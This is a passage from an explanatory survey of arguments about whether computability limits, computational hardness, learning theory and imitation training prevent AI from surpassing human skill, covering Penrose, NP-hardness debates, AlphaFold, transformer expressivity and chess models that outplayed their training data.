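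Penrose (1996) replied that the paradox disappears if the reasoner's official assertions are limited to claims that a particular computation never halts, which excludes S. He imagines a reasoner that asserts all the true claims of this type and no false ones. This example shows that a reasoner can trust itself, within limits, without contradiction. It doesn't show that human mathematicians are such reasoners, and the case against machines still depends on mathematicians being sound.

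In a 1951 lecture, Gödel concluded that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, or people can never solve certain mathematical problems. He believed that the mind surpasses machines, but recognized that his theorems were compatible with both possibilities.

### Accurate, trusted and human-level

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, a paper for the 2026 computer science conference FORC, use Gödel's and Turing's methods to prove something more limited. They show that no AI system can have all three of these properties:

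- **Accurate:** the system may answer "don't know", but any other answer it gives is correct.
- **Trusted:** some group of people assumes that the system is accurate.
- **Human-level:** whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it.

Let A now be an AI system that checks whether programs halt and always finishes. As before, the proof uses a program G that runs A on G's own text, loops forever if A outputs "halts", and otherwise stops. An accurate A can't output "halts", because G would then loop forever, so G stops. Anyone who trusts A can follow this reasoning and be sure that G halts, but A can never give that answer. The full proof also covers systems that use randomness or might never finish.

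The result does not depend on infinite loops. For any time limit, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that has a short proof that it won't stop within the limit. An accurate A must answer "don't know" about this program unless A runs for almost that long. They prove related results for planning and finding routes through a network. In another version, they replace perfect accuracy with rough calibration, meaning the system's probability of answering "halts" must be within 0.25 of the program's actual probability of halting.

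Trust is the assumption that gives people their advantage. Without it, A would still fail on G, but people would have no proof that G halts, because the proof starts from the premise that A is accurate. The definition of trust lets people assume that premise without deriving it. Panigrahy and Sharan allow the assumption to rest on mathematical proof, testing, or both. If it rests on testing alone, people have strong evidence that G halts but not a proof in the ordinary sense.

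A second program with the same premise could also work out that G halts. Only A can't use that premise, because A's answer changes what G does. Any person or program other than A therefore has the same advantage. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that engineers could build an improved system, A′, that solves G, but reply that A′ would have its own problem program, just as Lucas argued that an improved machine would have its own Gödel sentence. That is true, but a human lead over machines in general would require a single program that defeats all of them.

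A person held to the same definitions would fail too. Suppose Alice never gives a wrong answer about a program, though she sometimes declines to answer. Someone writes a program that emails her its own text and asks whether it will halt. The program runs forever if she answers "yes" within a day, and stops otherwise. Answering "yes" that day would make her wrong, so she won't, and her colleagues, who trust her, can all see that the program will stop. By the paper's standard, Alice is not a human-level reasoner. The same reasoning defeats her and the machine, but the theorem strictly applies only to systems that a program can run. It would cover Alice only if someone could simulate her.

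No real person is as reliable as Alice, and a fair comparison would allow the machine some mistakes too. A system that was wrong about one program in a million would not be accurate in the paper's sense, but it might be far better than any human at checking software. Panigrahy and Sharan describe their result as worst-case and say that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They also stress that human reasoning is prone to error and that they are not arguing it is superior overall.

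### No free lunch

David Wolpert introduced the no-free-lunch theorems, which are about learning from examples. According to the summary in *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), all learning methods perform equally well if every possible problem is equally likely. This can sound like a proof that no machine could be good at learning in general.

A tiny case shows why the theorem is true. Suppose that each of three days is either dry or wet. A forecaster sees Monday and Tuesday and has to predict Wednesday. There are only eight possible histories, and here is how two opposite rules do on them:

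| Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | "Same as Tuesday" | "Opposite of Tuesday" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dry | dry | dry | right | wrong |
| dry | dry | wet | wrong | right |
| dry | wet | dry | wrong | right |
| dry | wet | wet | right | wrong |
| wet | dry | dry | right | wrong |
| wet | dry | wet | wrong | right |
| wet | wet | dry | wrong | right |
| wet | wet | wet | right | wrong |

Every possible rule is right four times out of eight. Whatever the forecaster saw on Monday and Tuesday, two histories fit it, one with a dry Wednesday and one with a wet Wednesday, and any prediction is right in only one of them.

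The result depends on giving all eight histories equal weight, as if a coin toss decided each day's weather, so it can't be used to work out which histories are common. Real weather tends to persist. If Wednesday matches Tuesday 70% of the time, predicting "same as Tuesday" is right 70% of the time and predicting the opposite is right only 30% of the time. Brcic and Yampolskiy note that some methods do outperform others once problems have more structure. Languages, games and physical objects all have a lot of structure.

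A human brain is also a learner, so the theorem applies to it too. Averaged over all eight histories, an experienced meteorologist's forecasts would be no more accurate than a child's guesses. If that average described our world, nobody could have a lead at any skill that involves predicting new cases from old ones. People do have such leads, because their brains and education suit the world they live in. A machine's assumptions can also suit that world.

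### When a theorem could protect a human lead

Like any other barrier, a theorem protects a human lead only if it limits every machine but not people, and only if it concerns the skill that the test measures. In software checking, for example, Rice's theorem extends Turing's result to every nontrivial question about what programs do. It implies that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever delete a user's files. This would guarantee work for human security reviewers only if people could make that determination for every program and the job required it.

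But nobody has shown that human reviewers can judge every possible program either. Their job is to find flaws in the software that people write and use, and a machine could become better at this than the best reviewer while failing on some specially constructed programs. Similarly, AI systems have proved conjectures that people had left open, despite Gödel's theorem.

Even if Penrose had shown that human mathematicians escape the limits on computation, humans would be guaranteed a lasting advantage in other skills only if those skills depended on the same ability. Translating a novel, for example, doesn't require recognizing a Gödel sentence.

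## Computational hardness as a limit on machine skill

A program that solves a task in principle may be useless because it would need longer than the age of the universe to finish. Unlike the puzzles in Turing's and Gödel's theorems, tasks like this come up in ordinary work, such as planning deliveries or drawing up a school timetable. Several writers have argued that such tasks will stop machines from becoming much better than people.

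### How running time grows

The best-known example is the travelling salesman problem. A driver has to leave a depot, visit each address on a list once, and return by the shortest route. Ten addresses can be visited in 10 × 9 × 8 × ... × 1 = 3,628,800 orders. A computer that checks a billion orders a second needs about four thousandths of a second for ten addresses, 22 minutes for fifteen, 77 years for twenty, and almost 500 million years for twenty-five.

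A faster method, which Michael Held and Richard Karp published in 1962, never works out the same partial route twice. It takes roughly 2<sup>n</sup> steps, so the same computer can handle twenty addresses in under a second. But each extra address still doubles the work. The table compares this with a task that takes n<sup>2</sup> steps, such as comparing every item in a list with every other item.

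| Steps the computer can afford | Largest n if the cost is 2<sup>n</sup> | Largest n if the cost is n<sup>2</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>12</sup> | about 40 | 1 million |
| 10<sup>15</sup> | about 50 | 32 million |
| 10<sup>18</sup> | about 60 | 1 billion |

The available computing grows a millionfold from the top row to the bottom row. A million is about 2<sup>20</sup>, so the increase adds only about 20 to n if a problem takes 2<sup>n</sup> steps. If it takes n<sup>2</sup> steps, the increase multiplies n by 1,000.

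Computer scientists call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n<sup>2</sup> or n<sup>3</sup>. Nobody has found an efficient method that always finds the shortest route. Checking an answer can be much easier than finding one, though. To confirm that a proposed route is shorter than 100 kilometers, you only add up the distances. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers are easy to check in this way. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for it would give an efficient method for every problem in NP.

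Karp showed in 1972 that many familiar problems, including the travelling salesman problem, are NP-hard. Most researchers believe that no efficient method exists for any of them, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP. The essay *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI* gives examples from daily life, such as seating wedding guests, scheduling a meeting for a dozen people and packing a suitcase under a weight limit.

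### The argument that hardness keeps machines near the human level

Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, made this argument in guest posts on the novelist Charlie Stross's blog, which SelfAwarePatterns' *Are we headed for a Singularity?* (2014) recommended. Naam argued against the "hard takeoff", in which an AI designs a better AI, which designs a better one still, and AIs far surpass people almost overnight. He wrote that most interesting problems get harder much faster than they get bigger, and that designing minds is probably one of them. He calculated that if a mind twice as intelligent is four times as hard to design, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design only a successor 70% as intelligent as itself.

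That figure is hard to make sense of, because the AI could copy itself and get a successor 100% as intelligent, as the pseudonymous writer Gwern points out in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the most detailed reply to Naam. Naam's second post relies on a better model, which a reader, Paul Baumbart, had put into a spreadsheet. It starts with a mind of intelligence 1 that can design a mind of intelligence 2, and assumes that a mind twice as intelligent can solve a problem twice as hard. If the difficulty of designing a mind is the square of its intelligence, the next generations reach about 2.8, 3.4 and 3.7, and the series levels off at 4. If the difficulty grows exponentially with intelligence, the series levels off at about 3.1.

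So this model produces no runaway growth in intelligence, at least while the computing budget stays fixed. But with Naam's own numbers, the series still ends with a machine three or four times as intelligent as its designers. His argument concerns how fast and how far machines could surpass humans, and does not rule out their doing so.

Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, argued in Scientific American's *What the History of Math Can Teach Us* that because theorists have proved some problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers, people who can push back the boundary of what is computable will have work, "at least for now". He also expected a growing range of work to stay out of automation's reach. He gave chess and Go as examples of what machines already did well. Gwern replies that these examples refute the argument. Computing perfect play in Go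 on boards of any size is at least as hard as any problem in NP, yet programs beat every human player.

Gwern fills in the missing steps of the argument as follows:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve are NP-hard or worse.
2. Such tasks can be solved only when they are small.
3. So the best agent will solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals can.
4. Solving a slightly larger task brings only a slightly greater reward.
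5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. So an AI that became the best agent would have only small long-term effects.
7. If each AI has small effects, all AIs together have small effects.
8. So AI will have only small long-term effects.

Only the first three steps are about skill; steps 4 to 8 are about AI's impact on the world. Even the first three don't show that humans will stay ahead. Under step 3, the best agent could be a machine, and a machine slightly better than the best person is superhuman. Like the theorems in the last section, computational hardness could make a human lead permanent only if it limited machines more than people.

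The argument might still show that machines' advantage will always be small. That depends on whether its premises are true, and Gwern thinks steps 1 to 5 are all false or doubtful.

### Typical cases, approximations and extra computing

A proof that a problem is NP-hard concerns the worst case. If P ≠ NP, every efficient program fails on some inputs, but those inputs may never come up in practice. Programs have found the exact shortest tour for a travelling salesman problem with 85,900 cities, a size for which the Held–Karp method would need more than 10<sup>25,000</sup> steps. Better programs can prove that enormous groups of routes are too long without examining each one, which works well on many real maps. Gwern also cites a planning program that solved a satellite-scheduling problem with 70 million logical constraints in 14.5 seconds, excluding setup time.

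People rarely need the exact optimum. By 2007 researchers had a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible one. They could establish this without finding the shortest tour because a separate calculation proved a lower bound on the length of any tour. On a 100-kilometer delivery round, a gap of that size would be about 47 meters.

Another way around a hard problem is to change it. A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at finding its way, but the owner can put barcodes on the floor to guide it. All of this counts against step 1, because a task may be NP-hard in the textbook version but manageable in the version somebody wants done.

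Step 3 depends on how much agents differ in speed and resources, which complexity theory leaves out by design. Gwern notes that specialized chips and careful programming can make a program run many times faster, and that a rich agent can buy more computers. This reply is good when the number of steps grows slowly with n, but much weaker when it is 2<sup>n</sup>, as the table shows, and the supply of chips and power is also limited. But people can manage only a small n by hand, so even a small addition to it can be decisive. Someone who works through one step a second is about 2<sup>30</sup> times slower than a computer that does a billion. If both use the same 2<sup>n</sup> method, the computer can handle 30 more addresses, which is a large lead because no one could do much more than a dozen by hand.

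The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, likewise argues that to defeat humanity, robots would only need imperfect shortcuts that were better than our own, not an efficient way to solve every NP problem.

Against steps 4 and 5, Gwern argues that a small advantage can bring large rewards, especially in competition. The chess ratings of 2016 make the point well. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was about 2882, and the program Komodo was rated 3358. By the standard formula, Komodo's expected score against Carlsen in a single game was

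1 / (1 + 10<sup>(2882 − 3358)/400</sup>) ≈ 0.94.

If we treat that as a 94% chance of winning each game and ignore draws, Komodo would win a best-of-five match 99.8% of the time. A delivery company that shortened its routes by 1% could likewise gain a lot, because its profit margin may be only a few percent.

Gwern doesn't deny that returns diminish. A cat has about eleven times as many neurons as a mouse and isn't obviously eleven times as good at anything, but humans, with 113 times as many as a cat, have gone to the moon. The essay ends with a parable about two worms, each with 302 neurons. One argues that because mazes are exponentially difficult, a creature with a thousand neurons would barely outperform a worm.

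In the comments on *Many Common Problems*, its author mostly agrees with Gwern and calls complexity a "soft limit", which seems about right. For some problems, better answers take exponentially more computation, and no amount of intelligence will change that. But how close a given program or person is to the limit depends on details that complexity theory leaves out.

### Protein folding

Naam's own examples came from chemistry. He wrote that chemical modeling was still hard even though computing power per dollar had grown trillions of times since the 1950s, and that some important cases of protein folding are exponentially difficult. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which biologists want to predict from the sequence. In 1998, Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding the best fold is NP-hard in a simplified model where the chain has to lie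 on a grid.

In 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 entered a blind test in which entrants predicted protein structures that the organizers already knew from laboratory work. For most of the proteins, its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements. It made them using what it had learned from the known structures of well over 100,000 proteins, not by searching through possible folds. It also compares each new sequence with those of related proteins, because two amino acids that tend to change together over the course of evolution probably touch in the folded shape.

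AlphaFold does not contradict Berger and Leighton's theorem, because the theorem covers every possible chain, while living things use chains that evolution has selected partly because they fold quickly and reliably. If finding those folds were exponentially difficult, the proteins in our cells would have trouble folding too. An arbitrary chain might be hard for any program, and AlphaFold does worse on proteins with few known relatives, but biologists mostly want to know about real proteins.

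Naam was right that the general problem is hard, but anyone who had used that hardness to predict a permanent limit on structure prediction would have been wrong within seven years, because nobody had shown that the proteins of interest were among the hard cases.

### When even approximation is hard

A defender of Naam can answer that approximation also has limits, and since October 2026 they have had a much stronger theorem to cite. The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns how well efficient programs can approximate the best answer. OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of it, with a version in the proof-checking language Lean. As Scott Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse*, the conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximations is NP-hard.

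Suppose a host wants to divide guests between two rooms so that as many feuding pairs as possible are separated. In the 1990s, Michel Goemans and David Williamson found an efficient method guaranteed to separate at least 87.8% as many pairs as the best division would. Earlier researchers had shown that, if the conjecture were true, guaranteeing even 88% would be NP-hard. The conjecture is now a theorem, so if P ≠ NP, no efficient program can offer that guarantee, whether a human or an AI designs it.

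This limits where the reply "just approximate" applies. It works for routes on a map because Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell showed in the 1990s that, if the cities lie on a flat surface, efficient methods can guarantee a tour as close to the shortest as anyone likes. For the feuding guests, efficient methods cannot guarantee a solution closer to the best one than a fixed limit. Any skill that required solving problems like that one for every possible input would have a practical ceiling that machines could not pass.

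The theorem is still a worst-case result, because a guarantee has to hold for every input. It implies that each efficient program falls below 88% for some set of guests and feuds, but not that such sets are common or that any of them resembles a real party. A program may well find the best division of a given guest list and even prove that it is the best, and the host has no advantage over the program at this task.

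Cryptography is a better example of problems that are hard even in typical cases. A good cipher has to be hard to break for almost every key, since one that was secure only in the worst case would be worthless. In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an essay for the investment firm Pebblebed, Keith Adams (2026) suggests building obstacles for AI out of hard problems, as cryptographers do for attackers. He adds that hard problems are common enough elsewhere that AIs will probably be boxed in "just as we find ourselves".

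But people can't break the ciphers that machines can't break, and designers make ciphers hard on purpose. Nobody designed translation or medical diagnosis to be hard, and people do both reasonably well, which suggests that typical cases contain a lot of usable structure.

### Proved bounds and conjectured ones

Two results from late 2026 show how much it can matter whether a limit has been proved or is merely believed. One is about multiplying matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The school method takes about n<sup>3</sup> steps for n-by-n tables. Over several decades, mathematicians brought the exponent down from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected it to reach 2. In October, OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25. In November it added a proof that no method can do better, which Andreas Maier (2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI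 Claims, and Not 2*.

The other is about the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal such as a sound into its component frequencies. The standard fast method, from 1965, needs about n log n steps for n data points. In October OpenAI published a method that needs very slightly fewer. *The FFT Is Not Optimal* (Maier, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI proved the minimum for the usual model of such calculations, which is about n times the square root of log n. For a million data points, the logarithm (to base 2) is about 20 and its square root about 4.5, so the saving is at most a factor of four or five, and the new method's overheads could easily cancel it out.

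Expert opinion about where a computational limit lies is useful evidence, but it doesn't establish one. Anyone who called n log n a barrier in September 2026 would have been proved wrong a month later. Matrix multiplication, by contrast, turned out to be harder than many experts expected. Experts had been divided on the Unique Games Conjecture, which turned out to be true.

The proved bounds won't become outdated in that way. No future machine or mathematician will multiply large matrices in about n<sup>2.1</sup> arithmetic operations. However, the bounds apply only to the type of calculation they describe. The hardness arguments in this section are less secure because they assume P ≠ NP.

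An AI system found a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is awkward for Myhrvold because he thought that pushing forward the boundary of computationally hard problems would keep people busy. The system could find one even though deciding whether a statement has a proof of a given length is NP-hard in general, because the statements that interest us aren't the worst case. Human mathematicians have always found proofs for the same reason.

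### Is human-like behavior too hard to learn?

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, apply the same mathematics to building the machine rather than to the tasks it performs. They accept that human thinking is a form of computation and that a program with human-like abilities is therefore possible in principle. But they claim to prove that finding one by learning from data is intractable, and that whatever companies build in the near future will be at best a "decoy".

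Their proof gives an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, much better conditions than real engineers have. She can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them, with no errors or bias. She can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She has to use the examples to produce a program A, no longer than some limit K, that behaves in a roughly human way.

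"Roughly" is a very low standard here. Each situation s has a set B<sub>s</sub> of behaviors that a person might show, out of a set B of all possible behaviors. If 10 of 1,000 behaviors would be human-like, a program that picks at random succeeds 1% of the time. Dr. Ingenia's program has to beat chance by some margin ε:

Pr[A(s) is in B<sub>s</sub>] ≥ |B<sub>s</sub>| / |B| + ε(n)

Here n measures how complex the situations are. The margin may shrink as n grows, but no faster than one over some fixed power of n. Her method doesn't have to work every time, as long as its chance of success shrinks no faster than that. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning.

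The proof that it is intractable uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a set of randomly drawn strings of 0s and 1s, each labeled 0 or 1, with a promise that one of two things is true. Either a short, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to decide which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard.

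Now suppose Dr. Ingenia had an efficient learning method. We could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviors, and give the examples to her method.
2. Test the resulting program on fresh examples.
3. Repeat this a reasonable number of times and keep the best program.
4. If it clearly beats a coin, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

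That would solve an NP-hard problem efficiently, which the standard conjectures rule out, so Dr. Ingenia has no such method. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that real AI systems must go wrong in exponentially many situations, and that their apparent human-likeness disappears under rigorous testing. They extend the conclusion to single capacities such as language, reasoning and perception, which they regard as equally open-ended. They also argue that engineers could not build the parts separately and join them, because that would be an efficient way of building the whole.

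### Guerzhoy's rebuttal

The weak point is step 1, where the strings and labels stand in for human behavior. They can come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, and most such sources have nothing to do with people. Guerzhoy argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that this undermines the proof. A method that learns from human behavior might fail on arbitrary strings. It then couldn't be used to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and there would be no contradiction. The proof shows only that no efficient method can learn from *every* such source, and computer scientists have known something like that since the 1980s.

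Guerzhoy points out that the proof still works if "human behavior" is replaced with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs. The proof would then imply that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, but neural networks have been doing it since 2012. It would also imply that learning to tell dark images from bright ones is intractable, although that task is trivial. Human behavior has structure too, since people mostly speak in grammatical sentences and move chess pieces according to the rules. This weakens a possible reply from van Rooij and colleagues that the image tasks are narrow and have special structure.

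Repairing the proof would require a mathematical definition of human-like behavior, which nobody has, and then a proof that learning this behavior in particular is hard. The repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, the assumptions that a learning method brings to its data. Some neural networks learn from photographs easily because their design assumes that nearby pixels are related. Guerzhoy says we may never find the right assumptions for learning about people, but no one has proved that we can't.

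In response to Dr. Ingenia's ideal conditions, he adds that making a problem easier in some respects gives a lower bound on the real difficulty only if the problem doesn't become harder in others. Having to learn from arbitrary sources may make it much harder.

One possible answer draws on the 2024 paper, in which van Rooij and colleagues stress that people can, in principle, carry out any computation with pen and paper. If so, human behavior might include the output of very hard functions, which a learner would have to cope with. According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij has also publicly suggested that the proof's restriction to sources a computer can sample efficiently is important. Guerzhoy replies that this restriction still admits many sources unlike any human behavior, such as the output of a cryptographic scrambling function.

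He says that learning becomes easier if the training data include the pen-and-paper working. Without it, the learner may face an absurd task, such as predicting what someone will write when encrypting a message with a secret key, which a human learner would also fail to do.

The strong form of the claim is hard to accept because children learn to behave like the people around them from far fewer examples than a language model gets. So an efficient learner of human behavior exists, if we count what the child is born with as part of the learner. The difficulty would then be finding that starting point. Guerzhoy (2026) argues in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that evolution is relevant because it is a physical process that produced creatures with language. If no physical process could do this efficiently, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened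 on Earth. This is a reasonable argument against intractability in the technical sense, although, as Chalmers acknowledged, luck is hard to rule out.

Even if the theorem were repaired, it would have less bearing than it appears to on whether humans keep their leads over machines. AI-by-Learning requires behavior that resembles ours, so a proof that machines can't achieve it would leave open whether they can outperform us. A chess program that played like a human would lose to one that didn't, and a translator's client wants a good translation, whether or not a person might have produced it. Machines can also learn from sources other than human behavior, such as the results of games or experiments.

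### Limits on transformers

Stronger proofs exist for particular designs. Most of today's language models are transformers, a type of neural network that passes its whole input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all the words in parallel, which makes transformers fast to train but limits how many steps they can carry out one after another.

A shell game with five cups shows why that matters. Someone reads out a long list of swaps, such as "first and third" and "second and fifth", and asks for the final order. A person can update the order after each swap. A transformer that has to answer immediately must process a thousand swaps with the same number of layers as ten.

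William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that a transformer answering in one pass, with realistic limits on the precision of its arithmetic, can solve only problems in a class called TC<sup>0</sup>. These are the problems that circuits can solve by getting wider, but not deeper, as the input grows. As with P ≠ NP, theorists believe but have not proved that the cup game, with lists of any length, lies outside this class. If they are right, every such transformer fails on some lists once the lists are long enough.

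The limit changes if the model can write out its reasoning before it answers. Each word it writes becomes part of its input for the next word, so the number of consecutive steps grows with the length of the text. In the cup game, it can write down the new order after every swap. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2024) proves that transformers can then solve far more problems. If the number of written steps can grow as any fixed power of the input's length, they can solve exactly the problems that have efficient methods. For *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Zhiyuan Li and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on tasks of this type, including one much like the cup game. Writing out the steps made them far more accurate, especially when they had few layers.

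The one-pass limit holds only for one way of using one design, and developers got around it by letting models write out more steps. The theorems about these extra steps show only that some setting of a model's internal numbers would use them well, and training might not find that setting. Guerzhoy concludes that many skeptical arguments about language models are really about what training can find, even when they sound like claims about what a model could represent.

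Writing out the steps doesn't make NP-hard problems easy either. If P ≠ NP, a transformer that always found the shortest route would sometimes need to write an exponentially long text. But one commenter on *Many Common Problems* points out that a language model asked to pack a suitcase only needs to recognize the type of problem and run a program designed to solve it. Human planners at delivery companies do the same.

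## Whether a system trained on human work can exceed it

Developers build a language model mainly by training it on text that people wrote. Given the start of a passage, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word the person wrote more probable. If this worked perfectly, the model would write exactly as people do, which seems to imply that a machine trained this way could match people but never surpass them.

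The argument that a system trained on human work cannot exceed it assumes that the target of training is also the limit of performance. Training rewards a model for predicting what people write, while a translation test measures how good the translation is. A model that left out the mistakes people make would predict their writing less accurately but translate better. Predicting a text perfectly can also take more skill than writing it. A reporter needs no forecasting ability to write down last night's football scores, but a model would need a great deal to predict them.

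### Five ways to beat the people you copy

Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, works this out in a formal model. Each question has features q<sub>1</sub>, ..., q<sub>p</sub>, each equal to 1 or −1, and the right answer is a weighted sum of them:

a = q<sub>1</sub>w<sub>1</sub> + q<sub>2</sub>w<sub>2</sub> + ... + q<sub>p</sub>w<sub>p</sub>

Nobody knows the weights, so people estimate them from a few questions whose true answers they have seen, then write answers down. A computer learns to predict what people wrote, without observing the world. If one person records everything she has seen, and the computer starts from the same assumptions, it copies her exactly, errors included. Cunningham finds five ways for the computer to do better.

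The simplest way a system can exceed the human work it was trained on is by averaging out the noise in that work. If two people guess that a 100-kilogram pig weighs 90 and 110 kilograms, each is off by 10, but their average is exactly right.

Specialization helps because people tend to write about what they know. Hydrologists write a lot about water and entomologists about insects, so a model that predicts the typical answer to each question sounds like an expert on both. The same method gives poor answers on topics where the people who write the most know the least. For example, a model asked about the character of Virgos will tend to answer like an astrologer.

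A model can also combine what different people know, which Cunningham calls interpolation. Suppose a machine has two switches whose effects add up. Anna has seen it produce 15 units with both switches on, and 9 with only the first one off. Ben has also seen the 15, and has seen 11 with only the second one off. Neither can work out the output with both off, but a model trained on both their records can calculate that the first switch adds 6 units and the second adds 4, which leaves 5.

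The fourth mechanism is better starting assumptions, or priors. A model with better priors might detect a cycle in old records of the night sky that no astronomer noticed. Cunningham adds that the wording of the request would then matter. The model might give the astronomers' wrong answer if asked where Venus will be on June 16, because that is how people answer such questions. It might give the right answer if asked instead to complete the sentence "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be".

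The last is tacit knowledge. Many people can tell that a paragraph is persuasive without being able to write one. A computer that learned to predict their judgments could search for paragraphs they would find persuasive. In one experiment Cunningham cites, people preferred a model's summaries to human ones 70% of the time, although the human writers may not have been trying to write what the raters wanted.

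Noise and specialization can take a model past the average person, and even past the best single person on a mixed set of questions. Beating the best person on *each* question, such as a hydrologist on a question about water, requires one of the other three mechanisms, and in 2023 Cunningham found little evidence that any model had done it. A model can also fall short of people because they write down only part of what they know. Editors, for example, rarely write down why they rejected a sentence.

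### Voting and shared errors

The gain from removing noise can be large. Suppose nine judges answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever at least five of them are:

P = Σ<sub>k=5</sub><sup>9</sup> C(9, k) × 0.7<sup>k</sup> × 0.3<sup>9−k</sup> ≈ 0.90

Here C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose which k judges are right. A model that gave each answer as often as the judges did would be right 70% of the time, like the judges, while one that always gave their most common answer would be right 90% of the time.

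That depends on the judges making different mistakes. In each row below, every judge is still right 70% of the time:

| How the judges go wrong | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| All errors are independent | 90% |
| The same 20% of questions fool everyone; other errors are independent | 80% |
| The same 30% of questions fool everyone; there are no other errors | 70% |

Adding more judges barely helps in the second row and doesn't help at all in the third. Voting can even lower accuracy when questions are so misleading that each judge is right only 40% of the time, since a majority of nine is then right only 27% of the time.

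### Chess models that outplayed their teachers

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on chess. It started with about a billion games from the website Lichess and trained separate models on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500. The models learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without being given the rules, a view of the board, or any sign of which moves were good. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, on three of its weaker settings.

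The result depended on a setting called temperature, which controls how a model chooses among likely moves. At a temperature of 1, it plays each move with the probability it has learned, so it blunders about as often as the players did. Near 0, it almost always plays the most probable move, which amounts to a vote among the players. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting where every player is equally likely to supply the move in any position, a model at temperature 1 can't beat the best player in its data, because its expected score is the average of the players' expected scores.

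With the temperature near 0, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. Most of the gain came from a small share of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the 1000 model's chance of winning by about two percentage points per position on average, but by more than five in some. This fits the idea that weak players mostly choose reasonable moves but blunder in different places from one another.

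The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think its data lacked diversity, and they found that move choices varied less in the higher-rated games, though they could measure this only in common positions. On their account, a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but the same is not true of a 1500-rated player and a 2000-rated one. Voting removes slips but can't supply an idea that none of the players had. Zhang and colleagues caution that their results are no evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond human experts.

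Later work went beyond voting. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, invented a world of fictional facts and simulated experts who wrote about it. When 100 experts each knew only a fifth of the facts and made unrelated mistakes, a model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly, since the wrong answers were scattered and the right one was still the most common. Where non-experts shared misconceptions, a model could still do well if people wrote mostly about their own subjects. (Developers can also give better sources more weight. *REALM* (2026) describes a way to estimate how reliable each annotator is just from who gave which answer.)

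Questions that required combining facts from two different experts were much harder. The model got 34% of them right, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it got over 60% right. The model therefore answered questions that none of its teachers could, but because the experiment used a fictional world, it doesn't measure how often this happens. Abreu and colleagues also say their framework leaves out the discovery of new skills.

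### Learning from results

A machine that learns from results has no human performance to copy, so the imitation argument doesn't apply to it. The classic example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without studying any human games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the training, which works like this:

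1. A neural network starts with random settings. Given a position, it outputs a probability for each move and a prediction of the final result.
2. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move it uses the network to explore possible continuations, concentrating on the promising ones.
3. At the end, the rules of the game determine the score: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
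4. The program adjusts the network so that its predictions move closer to the actual result, and its move probabilities closer to the choices that came out of the search.
5. It plays again with the updated network.

Step 4 still involves a kind of imitation, but the network copies the moves it chooses after a search. Those are usually better than the moves it would choose without one, so the target improves as the network does.

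After four hours of training on thousands of specialized chips, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a chess program that was already far stronger than any person. AlphaZero won 28 games of a 100-game match and drew the rest. It had also found the most popular human openings on its own. Each game needed its own network, though, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on chess can't play Go well.

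Few skills have rules as exact as those of chess, but a program can still check the answer in many others. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the examples of a math answer that matches the known result and a code patch that passes its tests. The model makes an attempt, and the checker scores it 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the choices that led to right answers more probable. Nobody has to show the model a solution, and it may find one that no person would have written.

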